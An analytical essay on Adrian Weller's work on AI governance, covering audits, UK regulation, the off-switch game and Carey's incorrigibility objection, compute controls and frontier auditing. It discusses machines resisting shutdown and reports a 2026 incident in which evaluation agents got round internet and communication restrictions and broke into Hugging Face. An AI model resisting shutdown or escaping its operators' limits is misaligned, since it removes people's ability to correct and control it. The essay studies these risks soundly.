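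These mechanisms depend on each other, since auditors need good records and records that only the developer sees will not reassure anyone else. Avin and colleagues also suggested that cryptographic methods could let an auditor verify some claims without direct access to sensitive information. They proposed sharing incidents through anonymous reports to a trusted third party until the law required disclosure. Bounties already had a precedent in cybersecurity, where companies pay researchers for finding flaws and get time to fix them before they are made public. In July 2021, Twitter offered similar bounties for finding bias in the algorithm that cropped users' pictures.

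The paper also calls for more research on privacy and interpretability. It repeats two of Weller's familiar themes, that explanations should be faithful to the model and that developers should not use them to mislead. The paper is shorter than the 2020 report and omits its proposals on computer hardware, such as measuring the computing power behind a project.

Avin and colleagues mostly left developers' motives aside. This is a limitation, because an audit can show that a company kept its promises last year but not that it will keep them when they become expensive. They said that breaking a principle should have meaningful consequences, and they presented their mechanisms as a way to make regulation more effective. They cited the EU's draft AI law as an example, which included incident sharing, audit trails and outside auditors. Their position was firmer than Weller's remark in 2018 that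 the big companies were trying to be helpful. Still, it was not an attack on the industry, since two of the twelve authors worked at OpenAI.

### Courts and weapons

In 2022 Weller, Miri Zilka and Holli Sargeant published a case study of algorithmic tools in the UK criminal justice system. They sorted the tools into data infrastructure, data analysis and risk prediction. Many were already in use and might make decisions more efficient and consistent. But the researchers found it difficult to learn what the tools were for, who used them and how, and they often couldn't find enough information to evaluate a tool properly. They wanted agencies to document the goal of each tool, why it was better than the alternatives, and how the agencies would monitor it in use.

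This is a worse form of the problem in the bail example. Coyle and Weller had worried that policymakers might not state a system's objective, but here outsiders often could not find out enough about the system to ask what its objective was. Two years earlier, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation had recommended compulsory disclosure by public bodies.

Weller also served as Specialist Adviser to the House of Lords committee on AI in Weapon Systems, which published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, in December 2023. He provided expertise, but the committee's members were responsible for its conclusions. They found that the government had not met its stated aim of being "ambitious, safe, responsible" with military AI. They asked it to adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, and to ensure meaningful human control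 at every stage of their life. They also called on the UK to lead international efforts to regulate these weapons and to seek a ban on AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons. The case for setting a firm rule in advance is unusually strong for nuclear weapons, because after a mistake it would be too late to learn from it and correct the policy.

### Waiting for a law

The main weakness in Weller's gradual approach is that he did not say when the waiting should end. Some politicians thought it should have ended by 2023. In March of that year, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the government published a white paper that left AI to existing regulators and called specific rules for large language models premature. Lord Clement-Jones, who had chaired the 2018 Lords committee, expected "toothless exhortation by sectoral regulators". The Conservative MP Damian Collins wanted companies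 to have to show that their systems were safe, so that it was not left only to users to prove harm. Research from Weller's own institute gave these critics some support. Ritchie and colleagues recount that Turing Institute researchers had found in 2022 that regulators lacked AI expertise, money and good coordination.

Binding law can also impose the same duties on competing companies. Under voluntary measures, a company that reports its failures or pays for a strict audit may lose business to one that does neither. Delay can make legislation harder. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models, and won the election of July 2024. Peter Kyle, who had attacked the Conservatives for inaction, became technology secretary and had to deal with companies that, he said, outspent the entire British state on innovation. He recommended "a bit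 of sense of humility". Ritchie and colleagues suggest that the government may have feared losing foreign investment. By July 2025 it had still not regulated the development of these models.

Weller could reply that a law written in 2018 would have dealt with the wrong systems. Legislators at the time were mostly thinking about biased decisions and social media. The EU's experience partly supports that argument. The first draft of its AI Act covered particular uses of AI, and the European Parliament added general-purpose systems only in June 2023. But the EU already had a draft to amend, and it had a law by 2024.

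Waiting did allow the UK to build expertise. In November 2023 it turned a government taskforce into the world's first AI Safety Institute, with £100 million to test advanced models. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the institute moved as quickly as a startup, although it tested his company's models. The institute established the technical facts before anyone set the rules, as Weller had hoped experts would. However, it relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

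For uses such as lending and hiring, the UK already had laws on discrimination and data protection, so the lack of a special AI law mattered less. But these laws are of limited help to people who cannot find out that an algorithm has assessed them, as the criminal justice study suggests. The record is worse for the most capable models. Weller was right that the government needed to understand the technology first, but too optimistic that understanding would lead to action. The government accepted in February 2024 that all countries would eventually want mandatory rules for highly capable general-purpose systems. In April 2020, Brundage and colleagues had recommended a task force on how to conduct and fund outside audits. *Frontier AI Auditing* was still making the case for such audits at the leading AI companies in January 2026.

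## Machines beyond human control and frontier AI, 2018 to 2026

Weller knew the debate about highly capable AI well before most governments took it up. In an undated profile on the Future of Life Institute's site, he wrote that he had attended several of the institute's workshops on AI safety, in Puerto Rico and at Asilomar in California. The first Puerto Rico meeting, in January 2015, led to an open letter calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. The Asilomar meeting in January 2017 produced 23 principles, including one that people should avoid strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because experts disagreed. The profile doesn't give the years he attended, and the institute held another Puerto Rico meeting in 2019, so he may not have attended the 2015 one.

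In the profile, he was asked why he cares about existential safety, which means preventing AI from causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. He answered that he was passionate about making AI technologies "safe and ethical". When asked for examples of relevant research, he gave the workshops and his papers on trustworthy machine learning. He did not say how likely he thought a catastrophe was, and he seems to have regarded his ordinary research as his contribution to preventing one.

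### How far away general AI seemed

In the 2018 lecture, Weller said that we were "still very far from general AI" and warned his audience not to be misled by television dramas such as *Westworld*. His main evidence was that current systems lacked common sense. A captioning program described a baby with a toothbrush as a boy with a baseball bat, and a plane that had almost crashed onto a main road as parked at an airport. He also used a test that the writer Douglas Hofstadter had given Google Translate, with a passage about a couple who own two of everything. The program translated "his car and her car" as "sa voiture et sa voiture". Each phrase was correct, but the passage lost its point because French possessives agree with the thing owned and so don't distinguish "his" from "her".

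These were fair examples of what systems did in 2018, but they were weak grounds for a forecast. In the same lecture, Weller attributed much of recent progress to larger datasets and more computing power. He expected both trends to continue and to improve performance even without better algorithms. But he predicted such gains only for "narrow tasks of perception", which was too cautious. Large language models came largely from training on far more text with far more computing power, and they now handle passages like Hofstadter's easily.

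Weller said we don't know whether general AI is possible. He was replying to Chris Rees, president of the British Computer Society, who had suggested that it was impossible because machines have no conscience or consciousness. Some people think that if atoms arranged as a human being can be intelligent, another arrangement could be too, while others think we are more than our atoms. Weller also thought it "a bit harsh" to dismiss DeepMind's success at the board game Go as mere calculation. He noted that people had once considered chess the highest form of intelligence, but changed their minds when computers became better at it.

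Another questioner asked whether a machine could compress the 18 years of experience a person gets while growing up. Weller said that nobody knew how to give a machine all the abilities of even a one-year-old, but he expected rapid progress if somebody found out. Even if the training took 100 years at first, he said, computers double in speed every 18 to 24 months, so it would take only one year "after just a few years". A hundredfold speedup would actually need between six and seven doublings, or about 10 to 13 years. Still, his answer implies that general AI was distant because an idea was missing, and that progress could be fast once somebody had it. It is hard to predict when somebody will have such an idea, so on this view we might get little warning.

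### Losing control

Stanford, the interviewer, quoted Stephen Hawking's warning that full AI could end the human race. Weller recalled that Hawking had called AI potentially the best or the worst thing for us, and said many people had legitimate concerns about the long term. He did not think a machine would need consciousness to be dangerous. It might only need to be very good at a task. He imagined asking an autonomous car to go from Windsor Castle to Paddington Station as quickly as possible. The car might run red lights and smash through buildings because it was following the instruction exactly.

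Weller said, "At least for the foreseeable future, we're far away from algorithms being out of ..." He still thought people should work on the problem. Since it is hard to know what systems will be able to do far in the future, he wanted to start with methods that were already useful and would probably help later, such as those for fairness, transparency and privacy.

This is a sensible way to choose research when the future is very uncertain, because the work is useful even if the forecast is wrong. But it may not be enough. Transparency is the most promising of the three for keeping control of a capable system, since people who can see what a system is doing have a better chance of stopping it in time. Privacy methods protect people's data but would do little to restrain such a system. The panel at the 2019 safety workshop that Weller co-organised had similar doubts about how much near-term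 work would carry over.

### The off-switch problem

At the end of the evening, Stanford played the scene from *2001: A Space Odyssey* where the computer HAL refuses an astronaut's order, and asked if that would ever happen to us. Weller called the problem serious and said very smart people had long assumed that we could simply turn off a machine that went wrong. But a machine with general intelligence would work out which intermediate steps helped it achieve its goals, and staying switched on helps with almost any goal. It would therefore probably try to stop us from turning it off, even if it didn't fear death or want power.

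He then said that a remedy that "seems to be quite effective" is to make sure the machine never becomes too confident about what we want. If it sees someone reaching for the switch, it will conclude that it has misunderstood and let them turn it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell (2017) had worked out this idea mathematically in *The Off-Switch Game*. A robot can act, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a person decide. Suppose the robot thinks there is a 0.6 probability that the action is worth +10 to the person and a 0.4 probability that it is worth −10. The person knows which value is correct and will block the action if it is bad.

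| Robot's choice | If the action is good | If the action is bad | Expected value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Act | +10 | −10 | 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the person decide | +10 | 0 | 0.6 × 10 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the switch in the person's hands, even though it cares only about the person's interests and not about obedience. More generally, if U is the unknown value of the action, then

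E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is the value of letting an informed person choose, and the right side is the best the robot can do alone. When the robot is certain, the two sides are equal, so it gains nothing by deferring.

The result also depends on the person's judgement. Let p be the robot's probability that the action is good, and suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e in either case. Acting is then worth 20p − 10, and deferring is worth 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e, which simplifies to 10(p − e). Deferring beats acting only if

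e < 1 − p.

Consulting a person is worthwhile only if the person is wrong less often than the robot expects to be. When p is 0.6, a person who errs up to 40% of the time is still worth consulting, but when p is 0.99, the robot should overrule anyone who errs more than 1% of the time. So Weller was right to emphasise confidence. But a robot that learns well from people will become more confident about what they want, while one that stays very unsure may keep stopping to ask and be of little use.

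Ryan Carey made a more serious objection in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017), a year before Weller's lecture. The robot has an incentive to obey a shutdown command only if the command gives it information about which outcomes are valuable. If the programmers have made a mistake in its model of human preferences, it may not draw the right conclusion. For example, if they accidentally give it a model in which the harmful action is always good, it will treat a person reaching for the switch as mistaken. Carey thought obedience to shutdown should depend on weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small module that people can verify, rather than on the whole model of human values being right.

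The Off-Switch Game helps show why uncertainty might make a machine easier to correct, but "quite effective" is too strong given Carey's objection. Uncertainty works less well as a remedy when the designers have made a serious mistake, which is when we most need an off switch. Weller's example of the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow shows how easily such a mistake can go unnoticed.

It is also hard to build a machine that estimates its own uncertainty well, and Weller had listed this among the weaknesses of deep learning. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), including Weller, studied only uncertainty about whether a model's answers are correct. They found that asking a model how confident it was did not give good enough estimates, but that training it on about a thousand graded answers helped considerably.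 Uncertainty about what people want is harder to test, because nobody has a set of correct answers to check against.

### Whose values

Stanford had also asked if one could add a moral algorithm to a machine. Weller thought any short list of rules, like Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, would leave some cases uncovered. He thought having a machine copy people would not work either, because few people behave as we would want a machine to. He preferred to train it to do what people want other people to do, but said nobody yet knew how. That leaves open what the machine should do when people want different things from each other.

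He explored the subject further with Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup and Karina Vold in *Motivations and Risks of Machine Ethics* (2019). They thought there were good reasons to try to build ethical machines, but identified four risks:

- The machines might fail, or somebody might turn them to unethical ends.
- They might push aside value systems other than the one their designers chose.
- Their designers might create beings to which we have moral obligations.
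- People might rely on them so much that their own moral judgement suffers.

Since the paper has only four authors, it is better evidence of Weller's thinking than the much larger reports he joined later.

He returned to these questions on BBC Radio 4 on 22 December 2021, in the last episode of *Rutherford and Fry on Living with AI*. The series accompanied the Reith Lectures by Stuart Russell, one of the four researchers behind the off-switch game. Weller and Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*, joined the presenters Hannah Fry and Adam Rutherford to discuss whether a long list of rules or a set of broad moral principles should guide machines, and whose morals to choose. Weller also discussed AI developments on Radio 4's *PM*, probably in 2022 or 2023, judging by where the undated entry appears in the news list on his University of Cambridge homepage. The BBC does not appear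 to have published a transcript of either discussion.

A later panel is easier to check because the Francis Crick Institute publishes a transcript on its website. In BBC Studios' *Can We Harness A.I. For Good?* (2025), a 44-minute episode of *A Question of Science* released on 1 October, Weller and three other guests answered an audience's questions about their hopes and fears for AI and how people can control it. Brian Cox chaired the discussion, and the other guests were the novelist Jeanette Winterson, Steph Wright of the Scottish AI Alliance and the Cambridge machine learning professor Neil Lawrence.

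By then Weller had taken on several international roles. His University of Cambridge homepage lists him as a board member of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. He also joined the AI Council of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, to work on corporate responsibility, international collaboration and AI governance. He is a member of the World Economic Forum's Global Future Council on the Future of AI. These posts put him close to the policy debate, but they are weak evidence of his views.

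### Increasingly agentic systems

The papers Weller co-wrote from 2023 onward are more specific than his public answers in 2018, but he did not lead any of them. The first, *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* by Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), has 22 authors. They treat agency as a matter of degree and identify four characteristics that tend to increase it, especially in combination. Weller's imaginary car has all four to some extent.

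| Characteristic | Meaning | The car to Paddington |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Underspecification | The system can reach a goal without instructions on how to do it | The passenger gives only a destination and asks for speed |
| Directness of impact | It affects the world without a person stepping in | It controls the steering and brakes |
| Goal-directedness | It acts as if it were designed to achieve a measurable objective | It minimises journey time |
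| Long-term planning | It makes decisions that depend on each other, or predicts far ahead | It plans a route, though only across one city |

A system can be more agentic by this definition without being conscious or generally intelligent. Chan and colleagues were particularly worried about harms that build up slowly across society and about people collectively losing power. People could lose power if institutions hand more decisions to such systems, or if the few people who build them gain too much influence. Chan and colleagues also expected some harms that nobody had yet identified.

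They insisted that calling a system agentic does not shift responsibility away from people, which agrees with Weller's refusal in 2018 to accept "my algorithm did it" as an excuse. But they used "agentic" to emphasise that machine learning systems "are not fully under human control", while Weller had said that algorithms were far from being out of human control. The two statements are compatible if he meant a machine that nobody could stop and they meant ordinary systems that do things their designers never intended. The emphasis still differs, because the paper presents incomplete control as a present problem.

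### Controlling the chips

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) considered how governments could influence the development of such systems in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*. They took up the subject of computer hardware, which the 2021 *Science* paper had left out. They argued that chips are easier to govern than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, for four reasons:

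- Chips are detectable. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of them, in large data centres that use a lot of electricity.
- They are excludable. A government can keep a physical chip from someone, whereas people can copy data and algorithms almost for free.
- They are quantifiable. Officials can count chips and measure how many operations they perform.
- Very few companies can make them. ASML in the Netherlands is the only supplier of the most advanced lithography machines, and TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the leading AI chips.

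Governments could use this control to learn who is training large models, to give researchers access to computing power, or to enforce restrictions. The proposals ranged from an international registry of AI chips to technical measures that would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start. Some still needed fundamental research.

Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that monitoring could invade privacy and that control over chips could concentrate power in a few governments or companies. They therefore wanted to exempt small-scale computing, protect confidential information and review the controls regularly. They also acknowledged that better algorithms and hardware would gradually let people build more capable models with fewer resources. If algorithmic progress halved the computation needed for a given capability each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today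 would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, and would fall outside a rule that applies only above 10²⁵. Controls on computing power can therefore delay the spread of a dangerous capability, but probably not prevent it indefinitely. Some specialised models may also be dangerous without needing much computation.

Weller is 17th of the 19 authors, and the paper states that being listed as an author does not imply endorsing all of it. His authorship shows that he found the subject worth his time, but not that he supports any particular control on chips.

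### Auditing the companies

The January 2026 report *Frontier AI Auditing* deals with AI companies. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, had also led the 2020 report on verifiable claims. Brundage and his co-authors argued that publishing more information would not be enough, because many important details about safety and security are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. They wanted outside auditors to have secure access to this material, check whether companies' claims are true, and compare their systems and practices with relevant standards.

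The auditors would examine four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, theft of information such as the model itself, and wider social effects such as emotional dependence on chatbots. To make audits comparable, the report proposes four AI Assurance Levels. The first is a time-limited audit of particular systems, close to the best current practice. At the second, auditors get more access and examine the company more broadly. The higher levels lead to continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors, which might be necessary for an international treaty. The report recommends the first level as a starting point for frontier developers and the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced of them.

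A passing grade therefore means little unless one knows the level. Weller had already helped to show why deep access matters through the 2020 experiments, in which retraining concealed models' use of gender and race from standard explanation methods. But even an auditor with complete access needs a reliable test for the behaviour. If nobody knows how to tell whether a model would resist correction, an audit can usefully establish that the company has no good evidence, but it cannot supply that evidence.

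### The forecast after eight years

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. According to O'Reilly's *This Week in AI*, which credits the details to a talk at the Black Hat security conference, the agents had ordinary tasks and got round restrictions meant to keep them off the internet and stop them communicating with one another. The incident is a good test of Weller's claim that loss of control was far away. He never said how long "the foreseeable future" was, and a break-in at one company is much less serious than a machine nobody can switch off. But "far away" now looks wrong for the more limited kind of failure, in which capable systems pursue a goal past the limits their operators set. His example of a car that smashed its way to Paddington, which also did not need general AI or consciousness, was a better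 guide to what happened than his forecast.
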